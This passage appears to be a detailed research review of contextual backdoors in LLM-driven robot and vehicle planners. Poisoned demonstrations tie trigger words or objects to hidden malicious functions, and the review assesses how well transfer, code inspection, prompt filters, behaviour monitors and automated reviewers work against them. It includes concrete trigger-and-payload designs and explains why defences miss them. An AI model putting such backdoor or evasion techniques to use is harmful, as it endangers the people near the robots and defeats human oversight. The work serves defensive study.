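When the researchers added the trigger word to the users' examples without changing the correct labels, attack success fell, and it fell further as more examples contained the word. The examples in effect showed the model that the word has no bearing on the label. The drop was smaller in larger models, which seem to rely more on their training and less on the prompt. A user would need to know the trigger to use this remedy.

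Users who had the weights could remove the backdoor with about 500 steps of further training on ordinary text, compared with the 400,000 steps of the models' original training. Removal did not take more steps when the attacker had trained the backdoor in for longer. However, the models were small by today's standards, the trigger was simple, and the attacker did not try to make the backdoor survive retraining.

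BALD's document version mixes the two kinds more thoroughly. Fine-tuning teaches the model to react to a phrase, which then reaches it through a stored document at run time. Cleaning the document store blocks this route, but the model will still react if the phrase arrives some other way. A clean model that reads the poisoned document should behave normally. Jiao and colleagues also used in-context learning to prepare the word version. They first tested candidate phrases in prompts, which is quick and takes little compute, then trained the chosen phrase into the weights.

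An investigator who suspects a trigger word can find out which kind of backdoor is present by replacing the model and the prompt one at a time. If a trusted copy of the same model still writes the suspicious call when given the same prompt, the backdoor is in the prompt. If the trusted copy doesn't write the call, but the original model does when given a prompt the investigator wrote from scratch, the backdoor is in the weights. Customers can't run this test on an online service that lets them change neither the prompt nor the model.

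### Defences that find nothing to examine

Much of the work on backdoor defence assumes that the poison has gone through training. With a contextual backdoor, several of the usual methods have nothing to act on:

- **Checking or scanning the weights.** A provider can compare the model file with the official release or search its parameters for signs of tampering. The model would pass both checks, correctly.
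- **Further training on clean data.** This removed the backdoors in BEAT and in the tests by Kandpal and colleagues. A retrained planner would still receive the poisoned examples with its next request and would presumably follow them again.
- **Inspecting the training data.** No poisoned training set exists. The closest equivalent is the demonstration pool, which is small enough for a person to read, but each poisoned example looks like sensible code.
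- **Replacing the model.** This ends a weight-level attack. The poisoned prompt, however, would normally move to the new model along with the rest of the planner.

Liu and colleagues rule out methods that look at a model's internal activity while it runs, because their attack treats the model as a black box. They give the example of spectral signatures, a technique that looks for poisoned training examples by the unusual traces they leave in a model's internal representations. Their reason holds for a planner that uses a commercial model online, but a company that runs an open model on its own computers can see all of its internal activity. That activity depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so poisoned examples in the prompt could leave a trace even when the weights are clean. Nobody seems to have looked for such a trace in a code-writing planner.

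Zhan and colleagues had little success detecting a weight-level backdoor by sorting a poisoned agent's internal states into two groups, hoping to separate malicious steps from normal ones. The method flagged 45% of the malicious steps and 35% of the normal ones. If 1% of steps were malicious, it would raise 3,510 alarms in 10,000 steps, and only 45 of them would be correct.

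## Does the attack carry over to other models, planners, words and objects?

An attacker can redo the attack for each new target, with new examples, a new function and a new trigger object, or reuse one set of poisoned demonstrations unchanged. Liu and colleagues showed that the contextual backdoor works when redone for several systems. They do not report whether any unchanged set worked on a second model or planner, and nobody else seems to have tested this.

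Transfer between models matters more to some attackers than to others. A dishonest provider knows which model runs the planner and can tailor the examples to it, but someone who hides poisoned examples in a shared library does not know which models the developers who install it will use. Transfer also matters when a provider switches to a newer model and keeps the prompt, because the attacker never tried the poisoned examples on the new model.

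### Other planners

Liu and colleagues built a separate attack for each system. ProgPrompt had its own trigger words, function and trigger object. VoxPoser and VisProg shared the same colour words and helmet dog but had different implanted functions. After the VoxPoser results, they write that their attack "can be transferred to various code-driven agents". The results support this only in the sense that the attack can be rebuilt for each system.

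A set of poisoned demonstrations written for one planner would probably fail on another if left unchanged. VisProg's set teaches the model to call `HOI`. VoxPoser has no function of that name, so a program that called it would stop with an error, and the user would notice the problem. The examples would also be in the wrong format. Reusing the same set would therefore require planners that share a function library and a style of program. Two robots that run the same software package could meet both conditions, but a household planner and an image editor would not.

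The two vehicles in the study come closest to such a pair. For the full-size vehicle, Liu and colleagues used the same model, trigger words and poisoning method as for the small car, and adapted the control functions to the new platform. They do not say whether they also used the same demonstrations.

### Three models from 2023

Besides GPT-3.5-turbo, Liu and colleagues tried the attack on OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Google's Gemini. All three models date from 2023. Davinci-002 is a base model, so OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions. The comparison covers only NLVR, the VisProg task about pairs of images, so it does not directly test the attack on models that control robots.

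The attack worked on all three models. Gemini had the highest attack success rate, 94.3%, against 90.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo. It also had the highest False-ASR, writing a compromised program for 19.0% of instructions without a trigger word, against 9.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

The difference in attack success is too small to mean much. Most of the study's NLVR percentages fit 105 trials, so these results would be 99 and 95 successes. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 95.2% in another run of the same attack. The gap in False-ASR is wider, at 20 cases against 10, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 13 if the two models were equally selective.

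Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemini is better at in-context learning, so it gives too much weight to the poisoned task description and inserts the malicious call into too many programs. This explains the high ASR better than the high False-ASR, because the demonstrations contain a condition, "call the function when the instruction mentions a colour", and a model that learned better from them should also have learned when not to call it. Gemini seems to have picked up the call more readily than the condition. Another possibility is that the wording of the examples suited GPT-3.5-turbo better, since GPT-3.5-turbo had reworded them.

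Liu and colleagues do not specify whether they reran the 20-round search with each model as the target, but they say that they kept their default settings, which suggests that they did. If they instead gave all three models the demonstrations they had prepared for GPT-3.5-turbo, these results would be evidence that demonstrations poisoned for one model can also work on others.

### Other words

Users misspell words and choose synonyms, so Liu and colleagues tested words that were not in the poisoned demonstrations, which used "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully". They ran the tests with the small car on the lane-keeping course.

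They first tried four strings that resemble "slowly": "slow", "slo", "sloly" and "lowly". They present these as spelling mistakes, although "slow" and "lowly" are real words. The attack succeeded in 83% of cases on average, compared with 100% for "slowly" itself. They report only the average, so one of the four may have done much worse than the rest.

They then tried two words with similar meanings.

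| Word in the instruction | In the demonstrations? | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slowly" | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| "slower" | No | 85% | 75% |
| "tardily" | No | 75% | 65% |

Liu and colleagues use "tardily" as one of the words that illustrate their method, but they left it out of the vehicle demonstrations. If each word had 20 runs, as in the other tests on this car, the 95% intervals are 64% to 95% for "slower" and 53% to 89% for "tardily". The attack clearly still works with a different word, though it is probably somewhat weaker.

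These tests may overstate how well the learned link generalises, because the function's name resembles the trigger words. A planner with `slow_down` among its functions might well call it for "drive slower" even with clean demonstrations. Liu and colleagues did not test this. A stricter test would use a function whose name is unrelated to the trigger words, such as `HOI` with colours in VisProg. If a colour missing from the demonstrations also made the model call `HOI`, the model must have generalised from the poisoned examples.

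If near-synonyms also set off the call, the attacker can't decide exactly which requests produce a compromised program. For example, "Go past the slow lorry" contains one of the four test strings but doesn't ask the car to slow down. Liu and colleagues don't report False-ASR for either vehicle, so it is unknown how often the model called the function for instructions that had nothing to do with speed.

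### Other objects

The trigger object is easier to change than the trigger word because its name appears only inside the implanted function. Liu and colleagues replaced the dog with a kite and then with a balloon, again on NLVR.

| Trigger object | ASR | False-ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90.5% | 9.5% | 61.9% |
| Kite | 84.8% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Balloon | 86.7% | 8.6% | 62.8% |

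Here the attacker has edited the function, so the attack is redone rather than reused. The False-ASR column roughly shows how much the study's figures vary for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. VisProg's model writes its program without seeing the picture, and nothing in the prompt should mention the object, so replacing a dog with a kite should not affect how often the model writes a compromised program. Yet the False-ASR halved, from about ten cases in 105 to five.

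Liu and colleagues also left the function unchanged, with "kite" as the trigger, and showed the system five different pictures of kites. The attack succeeded 86.9% of the time on average, about as often as in the original kite test. The object detector makes it possible to reuse the same function for different kites. Zhan and colleagues, who trained an object trigger into a model's weights, found such variation hard to handle because an object looks different from each angle and under different lighting.

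The five pictures test different kites but not difficult viewing conditions. They were given to a question-answering system, and no robot was moving past a kite in poor light. The two runs in which the full-size vehicle missed its dog are a better guide to how well an object trigger carries over to the physical world.

### Newer models, and attacks that state the rule

There seems to be no published test of the contextual backdoor on a model from 2025 or 2026. Two surveys, *Rethinking Reasoning* from October 2025 and *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), rely only on the original study when they describe the attack. The evidence on newer models comes from related attacks, most of which give the model explicit instructions instead of examples from which to infer a rule.

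One of these attacks did use the same malicious text on every model. Heibel and Lowd (2024), in *MaPPing Your Model*, added a passage of under 500 characters to the prompt of a programming assistant. The passage was an instruction to include one of three flaws in the code: a fixed random seed, printed system information, or a memory leak. The model also had to solve a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks with automatic tests. Heibel and Lowd collected 6,560 programs from each model.

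They conclude that the models that do best on HumanEval also follow the malicious instructions best. The table below gives each model's normal score and the share of its programs that contained the requested flaw, averaged here over the three flaws.

| Model | Problems solved without the attack | Programs containing the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.9% | 99.8% |
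| Llama 3 70B | 75.6% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 69.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.8% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5% | 91.2% |

The results look more like a threshold than a steady trend with coding ability. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B lag behind, while the other seven models are within three points of each other, with the best coder in fifth place. GPT-3.5's low average comes almost entirely from the memory leak, which it included only 63.6% of the time. It often wrote half of the flaw but omitted the definition of the list that the other half needed, so it made mistakes in following the instruction rather than resisting it.

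A newer model therefore probably has the skill to write the code that the contextual backdoor requires. Calling one extra function is easier than building a memory leak, and Liu and colleagues had already got GPT-3.5-turbo to do it reliably. The result is weaker evidence about whether a newer model would infer a hidden rule, since Heibel and Lowd's text contained no condition and no examples.

Obidov and colleagues added the three-movement rule described earlier as a condition and tested it on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model. The rule worked in all ten runs for every combination of model, robot and room, except for the one early escape already mentioned.

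The same written rule worked on three models without changes. Obidov and colleagues suggest that powerful models carry such an attack more reliably because they follow instructions well. Their results can't show this, because attack success was already at its ceiling on all three models. The smallest, Gemma, did as well as Llama under attack and slightly better at the ordinary task (82 rooms escaped out of 90, against 81 for Llama and 77 for Qwen).

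The controller also forced every reply to begin as a command in JSON, so a model that found the rule suspicious could not have said so before acting. A planner that lets its model reason or ask a question first might behave differently.

### Inferring the rule on models from 2026

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* has the most relevant results on recent models, although it does not involve robots. The researchers tested Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between December 2025 and March 2026. The attacker is a provider who publishes a customised coding assistant with hidden instructions. The models had to find vulnerabilities in code, write comments, and write code that a trigger was meant to make insecure in one of two ways.

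The study compares several attacks on the same tasks, including the three below. InstructionAttack states the hidden rule in plain words. BadChain, described earlier, puts the rule into some of the example solutions and leaves the model to infer it. ARIA, the study's own method, has GPT-4o draft a malicious instruction and revise it based on the target model's behaviour. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the four models.

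| Task | Rule stated (InstructionAttack) | Rule shown in examples (BadChain) | Instruction tailored to each model (ARIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | 97.2% | 55.5% | 92.7% |
| Writing comments | 94.5% | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| Code open to script injection | 86.3% | 62.5% | 88.7% |
| Code open to database injection | 46.9% | 36.2% | 57.5% |

On every task, the models followed a stated rule more often than one they had to infer, and on the first two tasks the gap was over 40 points. Heibel and Lowd stated what they wanted, as did Obidov and colleagues, so their near-perfect results probably overestimate how well poisoned demonstrations would work on the same models.

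The BadChain column may also be the closest thing to a test of whether the same poisoned examples work on different models. The researchers don't describe tailoring its examples to individual models. If all four models received the same ones, a fixed set of poisoned examples worked on models from late 2025 and early 2026 in roughly a third to two-thirds of cases. The comparison with the contextual backdoor is loose, because the researchers used a meaningless token as the trigger and adapted the examples from attacks on other kinds of task without optimising them. Unoptimised examples also did badly in Liu and colleagues' own tests.

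ARIA's results show that a search of this kind still works on current models when the attacker repeats it for each one. A run for one task and one model took between five minutes and about an hour and a half and cost $0.41 to $23.21 in model use, so an attacker who knows the target model has little need for poison that transfers unchanged. The quality of the attacker's own model mattered a great deal. On vulnerability detection against GPT-5.4, ARIA succeeded 100% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the poison and 33% when Llama 3.1 8B did. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword their examples, so an attacker in 2026 would have much better tools for the same job.

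A high success rate for one model and language does not reliably predict the rate for another. The researchers describe ARIA as generalising well across programming languages, but its average success at vulnerability detection fell from 92.7% on Python to between 45% and 59% on C, C++, JavaScript and Go. It was between 5% and 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 55% and 84% on GPT-5.4. The researchers do not say whether they wrote new instructions for each language.

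Attackers who train a backdoor into a model's weights can choose how widely it works. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into reasoning models that act as coding agents, with success rates of up to 96.2%. They could make the backdoor work across different harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and runs its commands, or in only one. A contextual attacker has no comparable control, because the poisoned text has to work on whatever model reads it.

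### Would a stronger model follow the poison or notice it?

The attack may carry over to other models because a model that is better at in-context learning should also be better at picking up harmful patterns from examples. Earlier attacks on text tasks give mixed support for this, since BadChain worked best on GPT-4 but ICLAttack rarely succeeded against GPT-4o.

There is also evidence that recent models can recognise a poisoned prompt. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, GPT-5.4 audited instructions from earlier attacks and flagged InstructionAttack's every time and BadChain's 80% of the time, with no false alarms on clean instructions. When the researchers instead asked the customised assistant about its own behaviour, without giving it the instructions to audit, it flagged BadChain 60% of the time.

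But a model that can recognise poison when asked may still act on it. In the coding tasks, audits flagged InstructionAttack's rule almost every time, yet the four models obeyed the same rule in 97.2% of vulnerability-detection cases when it was part of their working instructions. So developers can't rely on a stronger model to flag poison in a planner's prompt unless they ask it to check.

A model that checked its prompt for signs of an attack would find fewer in a contextual backdoor than in InstructionAttack or BadChain. InstructionAttack writes out its rule, and BadChain's examples contain a reasoning step that does not belong. A demonstration that pairs "slowly" with `slow_down` contains neither, and the harmful code is not in the prompt. Heibel and Lowd make a similar point about their own attack, which the models' safety training gave them no reason to refuse because setting a random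 seed is a reasonable request in some contexts. An audit would be more likely to catch a mismatched pair, such as a colour and `HOI`, because a capable model might flag the call or leave it out as unnecessary for the task.

In the 2024 tests, GPT-3.5-turbo worked from function names and could not open the code behind them. A newer agent with a command line and a file system, like some of those described earlier, may be able to open the file that contains `slow_down` and read the lines about the dog. No one has tested whether it would do so during an ordinary driving request without being specifically told to.

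## Why does inspecting the generated code tend to miss the backdoor?

A developer who reads every program before the robot runs it can still miss the backdoor. In the driving example, the program is three lines long, and the developer can check that the loop ends, that the stop comes after it, and that the functions exist. The program passes all these checks because the malicious branch is in another file, and the name `slow_down` gives the developer no reason to open it.

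Programmers work like this all the time. A library exists so that people can use a function without rereading its code.

Some attack modes are easier to spot in the code than others. In the study's example of lost availability, the generated program has an extra line that creates a picture the user did not ask for. In the privacy example, the user asks the car to turn left and park, but the program also saves a camera image at the end. Someone who compared each line with the request could question both additions. The driving example has no extra line, because the user did ask the car to go slowly.

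### Two tests on 20 programs

Liu and colleagues tested code inspection on NLVR, the VisProg task about pairs of images, where the implanted function was `HOI`. They gave 20 compromised programs to an automated detector and 20 to a group of developers.

Fang, Xie and Huang (2021) built the detector, *PBDT*, to recognise Python files that let an attacker into a computer system. It counts calls to functions common in such files and uses statistics about the text, including signs that someone has scrambled the code to hide its purpose. PBDT flagged one of the 20 programs, or 5% (95% Wilson interval 1% to 24%).

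A VisProg program is a few lines that call image-processing modules, so the detector, PBDT, had almost nothing to count. Liu and colleagues suspect that it missed the programs because the malicious code is inside the `HOI` function. That suggests PBDT scanned only the generated programs. If so, the result is weak evidence of how it would have classified `HOI` itself.

For the second test, Liu and colleagues recruited five Python developers with three to five years of experience. They saw each instruction with the program the model had written for it, and judged whether the code contained anything suspicious or wrong. They flagged none of the 20 programs (interval 0% to 16%). When they could read all the code, including the body of `HOI`, they detected 13 of 20 (65%, interval 43% to 82%), and each check took 15.4 minutes on average.

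### What the developer test measures

The comparison mostly measures the effect of making the malicious branch visible. In the first round, the developers couldn't see that branch, so they couldn't have found it however skilled they were. Their only clue was the call to `HOI`, and to question it they would have had to know what `HOI` normally does and decide that the request didn't need it. The result of zero does show that none of the five thought an unnecessary call with a plausible name was odd.

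The 65% is harder to interpret, partly because Liu and colleagues do not state how many of the five developers had to object for a program to count as detected. Suppose that each developer judged all 20 programs. If one objection was enough, a typical developer would have caught only about 19% of them. If three were needed, the figure would be about 58%. Both estimates assume that the developers judged independently and that the programs were equally hard.

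The programs also seem to have shared one implanted function, `HOI`. A developer who found the branch in it once should have recognised it in every other program that called `HOI`, so each developer would tend to find either all of the backdoors or none. A total of 13 out of 20 is possible if the developers divided the programs between them, or if the function's body varied, but Liu and colleagues describe neither.

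They also report no clean programs, so the test has no false-alarm rate. A reviewer who called everything suspicious would have scored 100%. And if the same five people took part in both rounds, as the description implies, they could have guessed that the extra code contained something because the researchers chose to open it. A developer reviewing an ordinary update gets no such hint.

The figure could also be too high because Liu and colleagues probably did not try hard to disguise the function the developers read. They list code that is "difficult to detect even by human programmers" as future work.

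The paper concludes that inspecting programs can defend against the attack "to some extent", but its results support this only for the round in which the developers could read the function bodies. It also calls opening all the code "often unpractical". At 15.4 minutes each, inspecting 20 programs takes just over five hours, and checking each program before it runs would delay even a simple task, such as fetching a cup, by about a quarter of an hour.

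However, the body of `slow_down` stays the same until someone updates it, so one careful reading covers every later program that calls it. An update that changed ten functions would take about two and a half hours to review at the audit's pace, which is tedious but feasible for a company that sells robots.

### Who can open the function

In their example code, Liu and colleagues label the function body "invisible to users". That label does not fit most of the systems they attacked, because the designs are public and anyone who runs their own copy can open the file. For them, the 65% result from the second round is more relevant, despite its faults.

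The full-size vehicle may be different, since the study does not state whether a customer could read the code behind its drive and brake functions. An online robot controller of the kind Obidov and colleagues describe is probably the hardest to inspect, because a provider that keeps some of its instructions to the model private has no obvious reason to show customers its function library.

What a reviewer can see depends on who the attacker is. Developers who install a poisoned package usually receive readable Python files and could find the malicious branch. If the provider is the attacker, only people working for it can read the function, and the victims see at most the generated program. Hidden function bodies are therefore realistic when the provider is dishonest, which is also when the attack is easiest to mount, but much less realistic for a planner that a laboratory or company assembles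 from open parts.

Open code helps people catch backdoors only if someone reads it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes backdoors that attackers put into widely used open-source software, including the PHP programming language in 2021 and the compression library XZ Utils in 2024. These went unnoticed for days before people found them through manual inspection and luck. A performance anomaly gave away the XZ Utils backdoor.

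Inspection tends to miss the backdoor partly because an update can change so many lines. When attackers replaced a release of the file server vsFTPd with an infected one, it differed from the previous official release by 1,407 lines in five files, but only seven lines exposed the backdoor. A reviewer of a large robot library faces the same search, and would be unlikely to start with a function that makes a robot go slowly.

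### Why the harm does not look like a software flaw

Security scanners look for patterns that are dangerous in nearly any program, such as a hard-coded password or a system command built from untrusted input. They don't look for code that makes a robot turn towards an object and speed up, which a robot playing fetch also does with a ball. The household robot in the ProgPrompt attack threw a phone in the bin, but a tidying robot is supposed to throw things away. Whether an action does harm depends on which object is involved, what is next to it, and how fast the robot is going when it arrives. Most of that information is in the robot's surroundings, not in the code.

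The trigger condition is just as ordinary. The hidden check for a dog uses the same kind of camera query as the visible check for a bus, and a legitimate driving function might well check for dogs so that it can brake.

*RoboCritics* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that language models lack the physical grounding to guarantee a safe robot program on their own. In its system, GPT-4o writes programs from a library of predefined actions, and the system then runs each program and checks the resulting movement for collision risks, excessive joint speed and unsafe gripper positions. A joint that moves too fast is visible in a recorded trajectory, while the program may contain only the name of the movement.

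This argument explains why a pattern-matching tool would struggle to find the backdoor even with the whole library open, but it is less convincing for a reader who understands what the functions are for. Without knowing anything about the road, a person can see that a function called `slow_down` shouldn't contain a branch for speeding up. They can also see that an `HOI` function shouldn't return "dog" whatever the question.

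The attack modes also differ in how much they depend on the scene. Sending pictures of faces to an outside server is suspicious in almost any setting, and conventional scanners look for unexpected network traffic, so a scanner that read the function body would be more likely to catch privacy extraction than the crash.

### Automated reviewers in 2025 and 2026

PBDT is from 2021, and automated code review has changed a great deal since. No one seems to have published tests of newer tools on robot programs with a planted backdoor, so the available evidence comes from other kinds of code.

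Static analysers, which apply fixed rules to code without running it, miss most flaws outside their rules. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), they flagged about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark, SecEvalPlus. In another, RiskyPy, they missed 6% to 20%, even though its makers built it from programs that such analysers flag. The 5% figure is close to PBDT's only by coincidence, but it shows that rule-based tools can do that badly on ordinary insecure code too.

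Language models are better judges of short programs. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) compared a language model with Bandit, a widely used security checker for Python, on code that two human reviewers had labelled. The model's labels closely matched the reviewers', while Bandit missed many vulnerable programs. However, the model raised more false alarms, correctly clearing 77.1% of the safe programs, compared with 93.8% for Bandit.

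Defences built for code-writing models often don't examine the programs the models write. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 papers and reports that backdoor defences often look for outliers in the training data instead.

Four studies from 2026 give a better idea of what current tools can find. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on known security flaws in nine widely used C, C++ and Rust projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested agents on 1,800 review tasks from real software projects, and counted a bug as found if it appeared in the agent's top five comments. The bugs in both benchmarks are accidental, not sabotage.

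The other two studies used planted backdoors. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, put them into open-source server programs, compiled these into machine code, and asked AI agents to find the backdoors without the source code. Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool that runs a program on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of request it makes to the operating system. Lily raises an alarm when a new version responds to an input with a combination of requests that is unusual for it and that the old version did not produce.

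| Study | Reviewer | What it had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* | Eight AI agents | 265 known vulnerabilities in source code | 32.5% to 78.1%, depending on the agent |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Best agent (Claude Opus 5) | Bugs that people had found before, or only after, the code was accepted | 79.6% before, 64.2% after |
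| Grabowski and colleagues | Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | Planted backdoors in compiled programs | 49% |
| Kokkonis and colleagues | Lily | Planted backdoors in single code changes, or in whole releases | 90% of runs on changes, 83% on releases |

The eight agents in the first study missed 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities even when the researchers pooled their results. Those agents had to search changes of up to 2,000 lines, so an implanted function of about ten lines should be easier to find. But it may be harder to recognize as malicious because, unlike an honest mistake, it comes with a plausible description supplied by Liu and colleagues' attacker, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports cases in which agents trusted a misleading description of a change. The agents in that study also spent most of their time reading and searching, and the best one ran code in only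 9.7% of its turns.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another benchmark for review agents, argues in its introduction that code review is hard to automate because it depends on the author's intent and on context beyond the changed lines. Both matter when reviewing a function meant to slow a car down.

The compiled-code test most closely matches the situation of a customer who buys a closed robot and may be able to examine only its machine code. Grabowski and colleagues say a skilled human analyst could spot their backdoors fairly easily, but the best agent missed half of them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 traced a suspicious system command to the right function, then dismissed it as a normal feature without checking where the command's text came from. The agents also reported problems in 28% of tests on clean programs.

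These scores are rising quickly. In the ranking that accompanies the benchmark, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the best detection rate rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. One version of GPT-5.2-Codex detected 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. The ranking stops at models from early 2026, so newer models may well do better.

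Lily has the highest detection rates in the table and few false alarms (0.2% of runs on legitimate changes and 4.3% on legitimate releases). But most of the planted backdoors let an attacker run commands or read and delete files, which produces unusual requests to the operating system. Making a robot crash requires only the camera and motors, which the robot uses all the time. To trigger the crash, the generated inputs would also have to include a picture of a dog. Lily would probably be more useful against a function that uploads faces, though no one has tried Lily on a robot.

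None of these tools can help a reviewer who has only the generated program, because the three lines about the bus contain no fault. If the function's source code is available, a current AI agent would probably do much better than PBDT did, and might match the five developers in far less than 15.4 minutes per check.

Whether people kept using the agent would then depend on how many false alarms it raised. If it cleared backdoor-free robot functions at the 77.1% rate from the Python comparison, it would flag about 46 of the 200 functions in a clean library. Checking those 46 by hand at the developers' pace would take nearly 12 hours.

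## What stops the attack, and at which stage?

Liu and colleagues tried defences at three stages of their own attack: the prompt, the generated program and the robot's behaviour. Only the last made a large difference. A monitor that stopped the small car when its driving looked dangerous cut the attack success rate from 95% to 25%. Of the three prompt defences, two left the success rate above 80% and the other missed most of the poisoned prompts. Code inspection helped only when developers could read the function bodies.

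No one else seems to have published a test of any defence against a contextual backdoor. Beyond these few experiments, any judgement about defences has to rely on tests against other attacks and on how this one works.

### Filtering the prompt

Liu and colleagues ran their three prompt tests on NLVR, the image task in which the trigger words were colours.

ONION, a filter from 2021, looks for out-of-place words by removing each word of a sentence in turn and using a language model to measure how much more natural the rest becomes. A made-up trigger such as "herical" stands out. ONION flagged two of 20 poisoned prompts (95% interval 3% to 30%). Liu and colleagues suspect that it missed the others because colour words are common in questions about pictures. They report no test on clean prompts, so the two hits might have been false alarms.

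Even if a sharper filter deleted the trigger word "slowly" from a driving command, the car would no longer do what the user asked, because the word carries meaning. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in software agents that had backdoors in their weights. One agent bought Adidas shoes whenever a request mentioned sneakers. Having the agent reword each request first did not help, because any faithful rewording of a request for sneakers keeps the idea of sneakers. Swapping in a synonym would probably not protect the car either, since words missing from the demonstrations, such as "slower", usually set off the attack too.

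The next defence places clean examples between the attacker's examples and the user's request. Liu and colleagues tried adding between one and eight. The attack success rate fell from 95.2% to 80.6%, and normal performance held up. Adding eight clean examples to a prompt with four poisoned examples out of eight would have cut the poisoned share from a half to a quarter, so halving that share lowered the success rate by only about 15 points. The researchers expected more clean examples to weaken the attack further, but OpenAI's limit on prompt length stopped them at eight. Current models accept far longer prompts, so that would now be easy to test.

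The small effect fits the earlier point that clean examples do little against a precise conditional rule. Here, only an example that mentions a colour but does not call `HOI` would contradict the rule, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether their clean examples included any.

A developer could write such counterexamples without knowing the trigger by covering the words users say most often. For a car, the developer might pair "drive slowly to the gate" with a program that sets a low speed directly. The ICLShield results and Kandpal and colleagues' test with correctly labelled trigger words give this approach some support, though neither involved programs.

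The last prompt defence uses a demonstration retriever, which picks from a pool the examples expected to help most with a given request. Liu and colleagues tested one called UDR on a pool that was half poisoned, and 42% of the examples it chose were poisoned. The attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the main test, a difference well within the noise. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 63.8%.

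A retriever selects examples for relevance, which does not exclude the poisoned ones because they are relevant. It may even favour them when a request contains a trigger word, which is when they can do the most harm. The poisoned half of the pool consists of instructions that mention a colour, so a request that mentions a colour should resemble that half more than the clean half. The 42% is an average, and Liu and colleagues do not give the share for requests with a trigger word.

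Adding or rearranging examples also requires access that the victim may not have. Liu and colleagues note that users usually do not know that the example pool exists. A developer who has installed a poisoned package could apply these defences, but a dishonest provider's customer could at most type a few examples into the request.

### Stopping the car when its driving looks dangerous

The monitor that Liu and colleagues put on the small car came from earlier research on risk scoring for automated driving.

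The monitor on the small car looks for abnormal driving as a sign of a problem, without checking the prompt or the program. It computes a risk score using an image-processing neural network and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. When the score passed 50, the car stopped and dropped all its remaining commands.

Over 20 test cases, the number of successful attacks fell from 19 (95%, interval 76% to 99%) to five (25%, interval 11% to 47%), an improvement very unlikely to be due to chance. Clean accuracy fell by ten points, presumably because the monitor sometimes stopped a car that was driving normally. Liu and colleagues do not explain what happened in the five cases that got through, and they report only one threshold. A lower one would probably catch more attacks but also interrupt more ordinary trips.

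The monitor works without knowing the trigger because it acts after the hidden code has started to move the car, when the attack can no longer look like ordinary driving. Its weakness is that acting this late can leave too little time to stop. The small car had plenty of time in the lane-keeping and following tests because it drove at 1 km/h. In the full-size vehicle, braking in the last half second came too late. At 30 km/h, a vehicle covers about four metres in half a second.

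Liu and colleagues built this defence only for crashes, and doubt that one behaviour monitor could cover every attack mode. A car that uploads photographs of faces, for example, drives normally. In the shutdown attack, the monitor would respond by stopping the car, which is roughly what the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker might compromise the monitor, a serious concern if it runs on the same computer as the implanted function.

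### Comparing the request with the action

Other defences check whether what the machine is about to do matches what the user asked for. Two examples have measured results, both for backdoors trained into a model's weights.

Li and colleagues built ReAgent for agents that alternate between a written thought and an action. At each step, the agent's own model checks whether the action fits the thought. When the task is finished, the model reconstructs an instruction from the thoughts and compares it with what the user wrote. If the malicious behavior appears only in the actions, the check at each step should expose it. If it also appears in the thoughts, the reconstructed instruction should contain something the user never requested.

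The tests covered agents that managed files, edited databases and shopped online. In one database attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, malicious behaviour got past ReAgent 4% of the time and past the other defences tested over 90% of the time. Li and colleagues report a few false alarms, some of which occurred because the reconstructed instruction did not quite match the original.

ReAgent would probably fail to flag the driving example. The thought would be "go slowly until the bus is in view", the action would be a call to `slow_down`, and the reconstructed instruction would match the user's. All three would be consistent because the malicious code is inside the function. ReAgent might do better on the privacy attack, where the program ends by saving a picture that nobody asked for. Even there, it compares the reconstructed instruction with the user's only after the task is complete, which is too late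 to keep a photograph from leaving the car or to prevent a collision.

A contextual backdoor is easier to defend against in one respect, because it leaves the model's weights clean. A copy of the same model without the poisoned examples in its prompt could therefore serve as an uncompromised judge, whereas Li and colleagues have to rely on the judgement of a model that the attacker has trained.

*From Prompt to Physical Action* tested the same idea on a robot. The researchers put a second model, Llama 3 8B, between the poisoned model and the robot's controls. It read the user's instruction and the proposed JSON command, and blocked the command if the two did not match. The attack success rate fell from 83% to about 20%, with little effect on ordinary commands. The delay between instruction and movement rose from under one second to eight or nine seconds.

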